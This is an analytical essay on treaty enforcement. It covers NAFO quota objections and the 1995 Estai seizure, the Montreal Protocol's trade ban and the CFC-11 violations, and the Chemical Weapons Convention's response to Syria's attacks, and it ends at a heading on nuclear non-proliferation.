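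NAFO's *Proposed Alocations re Greenland Halibut in SA 2+3* (1995) lists catch shares of 16,300 tonnes for Canada and only 3,400 for the EU. Members usually sought consensus on such questions because an outvoted member could object. In a speech published on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament complained that the fisheries minister had forced a vote against the advice of friendly governments. Canada won the vote on 1 February.

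The EU objected a month later. Its regulation, available from Lexploria, accepted the total catch limit but rejected how it was divided. The EU gave its own fleet 18,630 tonnes, 69 percent of the total and more than five times its allocation. The regulation allowed the EU to stop its boats early if the combined catch of all fleets reached the 27,000-tonne limit. But if every fleet had caught its full quota, the total would have reached 42,230 tonnes, 56 percent over the limit. Canada would have had to fish faster than the Europeans or give up part of its share.

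Canada had already prepared to act alone, as the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Spain v. Canada)* (1998) recounts. On 10 May 1994 it told the UN that it would no longer let the Court hear disputes over its conservation measures in the international waters that NAFO regulates. The same day, the government sent parliament a bill that would let Canadian officers board and seize foreign vessels in those waters. The first regulations covered stateless ships and ships from six countries, including Panama and Belize. On 3 March 1995 the government extended them to ships from Spain and Portugal and banned those ships from catching halibut in the area.

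Six days later, Canadian patrol ships chased the Spanish trawler *Estai*, fired machine-gun bursts across its bow and seized it about 245 miles from the coast, outside Canada's 200-mile zone. Officers arrested the captain, took the ship to Newfoundland and confiscated part of the catch. They also recovered a net that the crew had cut loose. Its lining had a finer mesh than NAFO allowed. The EU had not objected to the mesh rule, so the trawler appears to have broken a rule that did bind it. Spain sent a patrol boat to protect its fleet, and Britain blocked EU sanctions against Canada.

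Canada and the EU reached a settlement on 20 April. Canada dropped the charges and removed Spain and Portugal from its regulations, and both sides reaffirmed the limit of 27,000 tonnes. They also agreed to put observers on fishing vessels and tighten inspections. NAFO members adopted the proposals on inspection and enforcement that September, and the new rules bound all members from 29 November.

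Canada gave up part of its fish quota in exchange for these controls. Its share of the 1995 total fell from 60 to 37 percent, according to a ministerial answer on openparliament.ca. The following year, the EU received 11,070 tonnes under NAFO's *Quota Table for 1996*, more than three times its original allocation. The EU gained this much larger quota by objecting, although the seizure did strengthen inspection.

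Spain had meanwhile sued Canada over the seizure, arguing that only Spain had authority over its ships in international waters. In December 1998 the Court decided by twelve votes to five that Canada's reservation barred the case, so it never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. Both sides had used opt-outs, the EU to escape a quota and Canada to avoid a judgment on its response. Japan followed Canada's example in 2015, after losing the Antarctic whaling case, by excluding disputes over marine wildlife from the Court's jurisdiction.

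### Making objectors explain themselves

NAFO members agreed to reform the right to object in 2007, but the changes did not take effect until 18 May 2017, after enough members ratified them. According to testimony to Canadian parliamentarians on openparliament.ca, a member could previously object and set its own quota without giving reasons. An objector must now give reasons, and a panel can review them. A critic of the reform said in separate testimony on openparliament.ca that the panel's findings are not binding. NAFO members would need a two-thirds vote to change the rule in response, and the objector could then object again. The fishing year might be over before this process finished.

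Two cases in the South Pacific suggest that review can be faster than the critic feared. In 2013 Russia objected to a decision that gave it no share of the jack mackerel catch, and within three months a panel found that the decision discriminated against Russia. In 2018 another panel rejected an objection from Ecuador, also within months. Both panels gave members an independent judgment on whether the objection had merit, which Canada and the EU did not have in 1995.

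It is unclear whether NAFO's reform has reduced objections. Even a clear fall after 2017 would be hard to interpret, because members may avoid objections by offering a likely objector a larger quota before the vote. Review probably deters weak objections more than strong ones, since a government with a good case may welcome the chance to explain it.

### What the right to object was worth

Supporters of objection procedures can argue that without one, the moratorium would probably have failed or driven its opponents out of the Commission. Norway and the Netherlands had left temporarily in 1959 in a dispute over Antarctic quotas. Objectors that stay must still report their catches and other whaling data, and they face criticism at meetings. Norway can also withdraw its objection whenever its interests change. Several countries that did not object or that withdrew their objections, including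 Brazil and Peru, gave up commercial whaling, although American pressure probably influenced some of them.

However, most governments that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry to close, so it required little of them. Only the whaling states had to change much, and the largest of these exempted themselves. The moratorium's strict text is therefore weak evidence that the right to object deepened cooperation. Supporters can claim at most that this right produced a common standard that the United States could then enforce.

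American enforcement also depended on circumstances outside the Commission's control. It worked while whaling states wanted to fish in American waters and weakened once they could no longer fish there. The United States also needed other members' votes, because Alaskan communities hunt bowhead whales under a quota that the Commission must approve by a three-fourths majority. Japan and its allies blocked that quota for several months in 2002.

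Norway's exemption does little harm to whale populations, because its whalers kill only about 500 minke whales a year from a stock of more than 100,000. But the EU claimed more than two-thirds of the halibut limit, and if it had caught that much while others fished their full shares, the total catch would have been well over the limit. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoids this problem for some decisions by making a majority vote binding on members that opposed it.

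## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions and binding adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest case that an agreement based on consent can change how states behave. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, once widely used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries negotiated the treaty, that every UN member later ratified it, and that the global phase-out of CFCs ended in 2010. Parties to the Protocol cannot opt out of tighter limits on chemicals they have already agreed to control, whereas whaling states could escape a new limit by objecting to it. States that stay outside the Protocol cannot trade those chemicals with its parties.

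### The starting condition and the trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It met both conditions in time. The consumption requirement protected early ratifiers because they did not have to limit their industries until most of the market faced the same limits.

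Article 4 required every party to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. In 1991 the parties listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, air conditioners and insulation boards, so that they could ban imports of these from non-parties too. They also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that experts judged this impracticable and the parties never adopted it.

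The Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Since 1993 a party has not been able to subtract exports to non-parties, so any such sale would use up part of its own allowance. This gives exporting countries a reason of their own to respect the ban on these sales.

Parties do not need to vote before they apply the ban, so the chance of a collective decision in the deterrence condition is effectively one. They need a decision only to make an exception, which a meeting of the parties can do if it finds that an outsider fully meets the limits and has submitted data to prove it. An outsider can therefore avoid the ban without joining by cutting its use of the chemicals.

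### Adjustments that bind and amendments that do not

Parties can adopt an adjustment to tighten the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. The Protocol also prohibits reservations.

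In the earlier numerical example, twelve members reached consensus only 54 percent of the time. If six of them were developing countries, a proposal would pass under the Protocol's voting rule 99.6 percent of the time. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule probably still influences bargaining, because a government that refuses to compromise risks a stricter limit it did not help to write.

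The original text only required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years.

Adding a new chemical to the Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state can therefore opt out of the new controls by not ratifying, but Article 4 then treats it as a non-party for that chemical. Once the relevant trade ban is in force, parties that have accepted the controls must stop trading the chemical with that state.

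A party can also withdraw by giving notice once it has been subject to the CFC limits for four years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. But a state that left to avoid an adjustment would face the same trade ban as any other non-party, so withdrawal is much less attractive than it was for Japan under the whaling convention.

### Payments and the non-compliance procedure

The trade ban alone would have pressed poor countries to give up a cheap technology that rich countries had used for decades. India initially refused to join and was planning to expand production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed countries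 had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Payment and compliance depend on each other. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because the promised help was inadequate can notify the secretariat. The other parties then cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it before their next meeting, which decides what to do. This protects poor countries from punishment for rich countries' failures, though it also gives them an excuse when the cause of non-compliance is unclear.

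The 1987 text left the parties to design the non-compliance procedure later. Under the version they adopted in 1992, another party or the secretariat can raise a suspected breach, and a government can also report itself. A committee of ten parties examines the case and seeks an amicable solution, but only the full meeting of the parties can decide on a response. The meeting can offer help, issue a warning, or suspend rights under the Protocol, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals, so a persistent violator can lose the same trade as a state that never joined.

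### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties must be self-enforcing. Such treaties give each party a reason to stay and rely only on threats that the other parties would want to carry out when the time came.

This rules out many penalties that look effective on paper. A bigger gain from cheating requires a bigger punishment, which usually hurts the punishers more too and makes them less likely to impose it. Parties can also renegotiate after a breach instead of punishing it. Cooperation is therefore often hardest when it would bring the largest benefits. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through such an agreement. Depending on the problem, "small" may mean fewer than three countries or as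 many as 200.

Barrett thinks Chayes and Chayes, like Downs and colleagues, overlooked participation in their debate, or confused it with compliance. The worst a party can credibly do is behave as though it had never joined. If the members can deter a state from staying out, they can also deter any smaller breach, because a smaller penalty is enough and costs them less to impose. If they cannot, even a treaty with severe penalties achieves little, because a state can avoid them by leaving.

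Trade restrictions can make participation attractive because their effect grows as more states join. In a simple example without such restrictions, twenty identical states each decide whether to cut their use of a harmful chemical. A state that cuts loses 30 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all twenty cut, each gains 40 and loses 30, for a net gain of 10. But each state's own decision to cut leaves it 28 worse off than if it had not, however many others cut.

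If the agreement also bans trade between members and non-members, and trade with each partner is worth 3, a member loses 3 for every outsider and an outsider loses 3 for every member.

| Other states that have joined | Net gain from joining, no trade ban | Net gain from joining, trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28 | −85 |
| 5 | −28 | −55 |
| 10 | −28 | −25 |
| 14 | −28 | −1 |
| 15 | −28 | +5 |
| 19 | −28 | +29 |

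When fifteen others have joined, a new member gains trade worth 45 with them and gives up trade worth 12 with the four remaining outsiders. This net gain of 33 exceeds the 28 it loses by cutting. From that point each state prefers to join, and each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. Below that point the ban discourages states from joining, because an early member loses trade with most of its partners.

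A starting condition helps states get past this point. If the treaty takes effect only when sixteen states have ratified it, no state has to join while the ban would hurt it. Paying each new member 10 would make joining worthwhile once thirteen others had joined, instead of fifteen. Real states differ in size, so the Protocol sensibly based its condition on shares of consumption as well as the number of members.

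The example assumes that members will actually enforce the ban. Suppose nineteen states have joined and one has stayed out. Each member loses 3 by refusing to trade with the outsider, and might prefer to ignore the ban. But continued trade would let the outsider's factories expand and supply the members' customers, a shift known as leakage. If the extra production cancelled the benefit of two members' cuts, each member would lose 4 by continuing to trade. The ban would then leave each member better off by 1, so the outsider should expect them to apply it. If each member lost only 1 through leakage, the ban would leave them worse off by 2, and the outsider could reasonably hope that they would not apply it.

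Barrett argues that fear of leakage made Montreal's threat of trade restrictions believable, and that the parties never had to impose them because the threat was enough to change behaviour. This makes the ban's effect hard to measure, since states joined for several reasons. India's refusal to join before the Fund existed suggests that the threat was not enough for every country, although the treaty was very new at the time.

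Barrett thought the trade ban probably broke world trade rules against discrimination, though no government had complained by the time he wrote. He considered the ban fair only against states that benefit from protecting the ozone layer while leaving others to pay. Payments to poor countries helped to justify the ban as well as to attract members.

### Russia and the other successor states

The collapse of the Soviet Union raised the problem of non-compliance by a large producer that had already joined the treaty. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and two other eastern European countries told the parties that they could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The committee treated the statement as a report of non-compliance. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it was not classed as a developing country.

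That December the parties adopted a decision that largely confined Russia's exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet republics and tied foreign aid to Russia's progress. Russia objected but had no veto. In 1998 the parties agreed on timetables for several other successor states, including Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic countries, and warned that states that missed their deadlines might lose their supplies from abroad. Several Western governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped pay for the phase-out. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

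Barrett credits a threat to restrict trade, which he describes as more implicit than explicit. Financial aid was probably at least as important, because Russian ministries in the mid-1990s could hardly pay their staff and a trade penalty would not have financed new equipment. But with aid alone, Russian factories could have sold CFCs abroad at a profit while they waited for the money. The case supports both Chayes and Chayes, who recommend help for states that lack the means to comply, and Downs and colleagues, who expect deep commitments to need penalties.

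### The unexpected emissions of CFC-11

A later violation was harder to detect because no government reported it. The parties had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, since 2006. Old foam and equipment still released it, but the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen faster as these stocks ran down. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012.

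Measurements from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration showed that the gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, which pointed to a source in the north. After 2012, autumn air that carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia to an observatory in Hawaii also began to carry extra CFC-11.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an average of 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012. Their simulations showed that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for part of the slowdown in the gas's decline, in which case the true increase could be as little as half that size. Demolition of old buildings could not plausibly explain the rest, because old stocks would have had to leak about twice as fast as they had fifteen years earlier.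 The team concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) narrowed down the source using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. It estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The standard deviation was 3,000 tonnes, so an increase is very likely but its size is uncertain. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. It is unclear whether the rest came from China or elsewhere, because much of the world has no station close enough to detect a regional source.

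The chemical evidence agreed with a campaign group's investigation on the ground, which in 2018 documented widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers (EIA, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 also rose in eastern China, which suggests that factories there were making CFC-11 as well as using it.

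Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants over several years, according to The Conversation (2019), and stepped up inspections after the findings became public. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also fell back. However, the new foam still contains between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that will escape over the coming decades.

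The parties asked for more research and better monitoring but did not impose trade penalties on China. The timing suggests that exposure helped, although the Chinese government had its own reasons to act against firms that were breaking Chinese law. The case is therefore weaker evidence that exposure would work against a government that deliberately breaks the rules.

Detection took about six years and depended on scientists outside the treaty's reporting system. It worked because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and has almost no natural source, so a few stations can detect a change. Even so, *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* notes that uncertainty about leaks from old equipment makes illicit emissions difficult to quantify. The Protocol also allows manufacturers to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of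 HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that scientists must account for these sources before they can tell whether unexpected emissions are violations.

### Whether the problem was simply easy

Sceptics attribute the Protocol's success to the nature of the problem rather than to the treaty. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes soon became available. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the agreement was therefore fairly shallow for those states. Barrett agrees that conditions were unusually favourable. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to profit from selling the replacements.

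This explains why the United States and other rich countries were willing to cut CFCs, but it explains less well why countries that planned to use more gave up those plans. There were few producers in 1987, but the number could have grown because the technology was old and demand in Asia was rising. Without the trade ban, companies could have moved to non-parties and sold their products back to the parties. The treaty also encouraged manufacturers to develop substitutes by assuring them of a market.

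The return of CFC-11 after 2012 is further evidence that the rules were still needed after substitutes became available. Some foam makers still preferred the banned chemical decades after alternatives had appeared. The favourable conditions did make enforcement much easier, however. The cost of complying was modest, so a modest trade penalty could outweigh it, and the parties could impose that penalty at little cost to themselves. The same design would be less reliable if countries had to give up a technology that gave them a large economic or military advantage.

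The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a weaker penalty than the Montreal Protocol and no trade ban. Nearly all goods cause some emissions, so a ban wide enough to stop leakage would also have hurt the countries imposing it. Under rules negotiated in 2001, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one to cancel out the penalty. The rules were also not legally binding, because the parties never adopted the amendment that would have made them so.

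Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level during 2008–2012. In 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above that target. Canada gave a year's notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left about two weeks before the period ended, when no one could yet formally assess its compliance or penalize it. Kyoto's withdrawal clause was almost the same as Montreal's, but Canada did not lose any trade by using it.

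## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria: recommended measures

The threat behind the Montreal Protocol was a trade ban that applied without a vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members must vote to penalise another member and can only recommend trade limits. The convention prohibits its 193 members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. After three attacks in March 2017, the other members took four years to suspend Syria's voting rights and more than six to recommend limits on its imports.

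### Article XII and the voting rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the convention. All member states sit in its Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and its Secretariat employs the inspectors.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out what members can do about a breach. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state fails, the Conference may suspend its rights under the convention until it complies. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, such as trade limits. In especially grave cases, it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Article XII does not authorise force, and the Conference cannot expel a member, according to Syria Direct. The limit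 on expulsion is sensible because expulsion would free a violator from inspection.

No member has a veto. The Conference first seeks consensus and, if that fails, can decide after a pause by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council needs two-thirds of its full membership, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that suspected breaches need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block. But the Council worked mainly by consensus for its first fifteen years and postponed decisions when it could not reach consensus.

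Cooperation worked well enough when states were willing to comply. At the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, often because governments lacked expertise or suitable laws, and the OPCW helped them catch up. The United States and Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. Members briefly considered using Article XII but decided it would be counterproductive, and instead asked for timetables, regular reports and site visits. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as good management of a practical problem, since both governments wanted to destroy the weapons but the work was slow, expensive and dangerous.

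### The inspection that no state has requested

Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 members) vote within hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The WTO's reversed consensus rule is similar, but it requires every member to agree before a measure is stopped.

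No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The voting rule cannot be the main reason, because states also did not use a stronger power over Syria. In September 2013 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any Syrian site that a member linked to the chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's director-general thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The Council could not stop these inspections. Trapp suggests that governments feared the political risks, and that a failed first attempt could have damaged the procedure.

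The state that makes the request also bears most of the burden. It has to name a place, which may reveal what its spies know. The accused state can delay access for up to 120 hours and shield areas it calls confidential. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, and the Council may ask whether the requesting state abused its right and should pay some of the cost. A government that wins a WTO case gets better access to a market, but exposing a hidden weapons store benefits every member, so each has some reason to leave the request to someone else.

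Governments usually had less confrontational options than requesting a challenge inspection. After the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain relied on a police investigation and asked the OPCW only for technical help, mainly to confirm which poison the attackers had used. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. Every year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile.

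### Joining under threat

In August 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A commonly cited death toll is more than 1,400, though other counts are lower. The United States prepared air strikes but called them off after Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September.

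Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals at 26 locations. A joint OPCW and UN mission removed or destroyed the declared stockpile within about a year, during a civil war. The OPCW (2026) has also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

Obama's warning in 2012 failed to deter the attack, but the threat of air strikes in 2013 secured a large and measurable concession. The convention made that concession easier to carry out by giving President Bashar al-Assad a legal obligation he could accept instead of an American ultimatum, and by supplying inspectors who could check what he handed over. Assad probably would not have joined without the threat, since Syria had stayed outside the convention for its first sixteen years.

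### Assigning responsibility

Reports of new chemical attacks reached the OPCW in 2014. With the Syrian government's consent, the director-general set up one team to establish whether the reported attacks had involved chemical weapons and another to check Syria's declaration. This avoided a confrontation over access. However, OPCW members had not negotiated the teams' terms of reference, so Syria and Russia could more easily accuse the teams of bias or poor procedure.

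Neither team had the job of naming the attacker, so in August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, staffed by the UN and the OPCW, to do it. By October 2016 it had attributed three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian government forces, and one to the Islamic State group. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. Less than four weeks later the Syrian air force dropped a sarin bomb on the northern town of Ltamenah, in the first of three attacks there that March. The vetoes had shown the government that the Security Council would not punish it, though they may not have influenced the decision to attack.

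On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons attributed it to Syria on 26 October. Russia had vetoed an extension of their mandate two days earlier, and in November it ended the investigation by vetoing two more draft extensions.

OPCW members then created a replacement that Russia could not veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Opponents argued that this amounted to amending the convention and infringed on the Security Council's authority. The new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria had carried out the Ltamenah attacks, two with sarin and one with chlorine. It later reached the same conclusion about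 chlorine attacks at Saraqeb in February 2018 and at Douma, near Damascus, two months later.

The United States had acted before these findings. Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, it fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase. OPCW investigators later concluded that the aircraft that dropped sarin on Ltamenah had also taken off from there. Aircraft were using the base again within days. A week after the Douma attack, which killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. Neither operation had UN authorisation.

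### Suspension and recommended limits

On 9 July 2020, the OPCW Council responded to the Ltamenah findings by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons involved and to correct its original declaration. Syria completed none of these measures.

On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the first time the OPCW had done this to a member. Russia, China and Iran voted against. FDD (2021), an American think tank that wanted tougher action, notes that another 57 members did not vote. Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation's governing bodies. It still had to accept inspections and meet its other obligations. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*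 (2021) called the suspension "largely symbolic", which is fair, since Syria had never had enough votes to block a decision.

The Conference used the remaining parts of Article XII on 30 November 2023. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023) recommended that members, acting "in accordance with national laws", stop supplying Syria with certain chemical ingredients, and with equipment and technology that could help make weapons. The decision also asked members to help criminal investigations of the attacks, and brought the matter to the UN's attention.

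The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to Newsday. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the proposal passed with 87 percent of the votes cast but the support of only 36 percent of the membership. In 2021 the figures were 85 and 45 percent. The rule allowed the proposal to pass without broad support, but a recommended sanction needs that support when members apply it.

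Many Western governments already restricted these exports under their own laws, so the recommendation probably changed little for them. Governments friendly to Syria were the most likely to keep trading with it. Syria rejected the decision within days.

The delays after these attacks varied enormously:

| Attack | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Syria joins the convention under threat of air strikes | 24 days |
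| Ltamenah, March 2017 | OPCW team attributes the attacks to Syria | 3 years |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Suspension of voting rights | 4 years 1 month |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Recommended limits on transfers | 6 years 8 months |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | American missile strike | 3 days |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint UN and OPCW team attributes the attack to Syria | Almost 7 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | American, British and French strikes | 7 days |
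| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW team attributes the attack to Syria | 4 years 9 months |

Some of the delay was unavoidable because investigators need more time than a government acting on its own intelligence. But more than a year passed between the 2018 vote and the launch of the attribution team, and members took another year after the team's first report to impose their mildest penalty.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

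Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help find and destroy what remained of his chemical weapons. In October 2025 the Council approved faster destruction on site. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government.

War in the region delayed the work, and inspectors had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026. When they returned in May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70, and says that inspectors also found sarin ingredients and mixing equipment. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some bombs matched the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the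 rockets matched the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The Ghouta-type rockets strongly support this, because officials are very unlikely to have overlooked weapons that had just nearly led to an American attack on their country.

In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. The suspension decision had required Syria to correct its declaration in full first, but in February the OPCW (2026) still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration to be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Members seem to have treated cooperation as enough, which was reasonable since those in power had not hidden the weapons themselves.

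Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), the government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and in early November inspectors identified more equipment that they think belonged to the programme. The search may take years. AP (2026) reports that the OPCW suspects about 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria declared.

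### What deterred Syria and what did not

The OPCW's own penalties almost certainly did not deter the attacks. By 2021 the US government had assessed that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons at least 50 times since joining the convention, according to HSToday. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to give up a useful weapon to keep its vote at the OPCW, so the full penalty was far too small to meet the deterrence condition. The gains from an attack could also be immediate. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within a day or so of the attack there, and no later penalty would reverse that.

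Detection worked much better for attacks than for hidden weapons. Attacks leave victims, bomb fragments and chemical traces, and investigators confirmed many attacks despite poor access. From 2014, the Secretariat doubted Syria's declaration, but it could not prove what was missing until a new government opened the sites. A challenge inspection might have exposed a store earlier if some member had known where to look, but the previous government could have used the permitted delay to move the weapons, or refused entry. A refusal would at least have given members a clear breach to act on years before 2021.

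Outside force has a better but still mixed record. The American strike of April 2017 did not stop chemical attacks, which continued at Saraqeb and Douma. But both attacks used chlorine, and investigators have not attributed any sarin attack since the strike to the government. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that the government still had bombs and ingredients for sarin, so a lack of means probably does not explain the shift to chlorine. Fear of another strike may have made the government more careful, but chlorine also has many legal uses and is easy to obtain. Reported attacks became rare after the larger strikes of April 2018, but by then the government had recaptured most of the areas around Damascus where it had used gas.

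Destroying the declared stockpile probably limited the harm more reliably than any punishment did. No later attack approached the death toll at Ghouta, and the government would have had far more sarin if it had kept all 1,300 tons of chemicals. The destruction was an incomplete form of deterrence by denial, and it depended on an outside threat to begin.

### Whether the convention succeeded

Defenders of the convention can point out that, beyond Syria, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, and that the OPCW has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile from the Cold War. In Syria, the OPCW kept investigating who was responsible for chemical attacks after Russia ended the Security Council's investigation. Its Secretariat can pass evidence to a UN body that assists national prosecutors, who may prosecute individual commanders even when members cannot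 agree to punish their state. Because Syria remained a member throughout, the new government inherited its obligations, and the inspectors already knew which questions to ask.

Critics can reply that members penalised Syria only after most of the damage was done. The New Arab's *Assad regime 'rejects' OPCW vote curbing chemical exports* (2023) reports that many Syrians welcomed the decision but thought it came too late. The discoveries of 2026 support this criticism, because they resulted from Assad's overthrow and owed little to the suspension or the recommended limits. Russia, by contrast, objected that the vote to suspend Syria broke a long practice of consensus, according to a UN record of a 2021 Security Council meeting. But requiring consensus would have let Syria veto its own punishment.

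The Arms Control Association proposed that members decide in advance which rights a violator would lose. This could shorten the argument after an attack, and members could go further by making suspension automatic once investigators assign blame. Automatic suspension would have brought Syria's suspension forward by about a year. Syria would still have lost only its vote and its eligibility for office, three years after the attacks on Ltamenah.

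## Nuclear non-proliferation: North Korea's exit and Iran's sanctions

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could only recommend trade limits against Syria. When a state breaks the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the UN Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. It ordered them against North Korea, which had left the treaty and went on building nuclear weapons, and against Iran. Governments now disagree about whether the sanctions against Iran are in force.

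The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, which all tested a weapon before 1967 and are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, including technology that can also produce material for bombs.

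### From an inspector's report to a penalty

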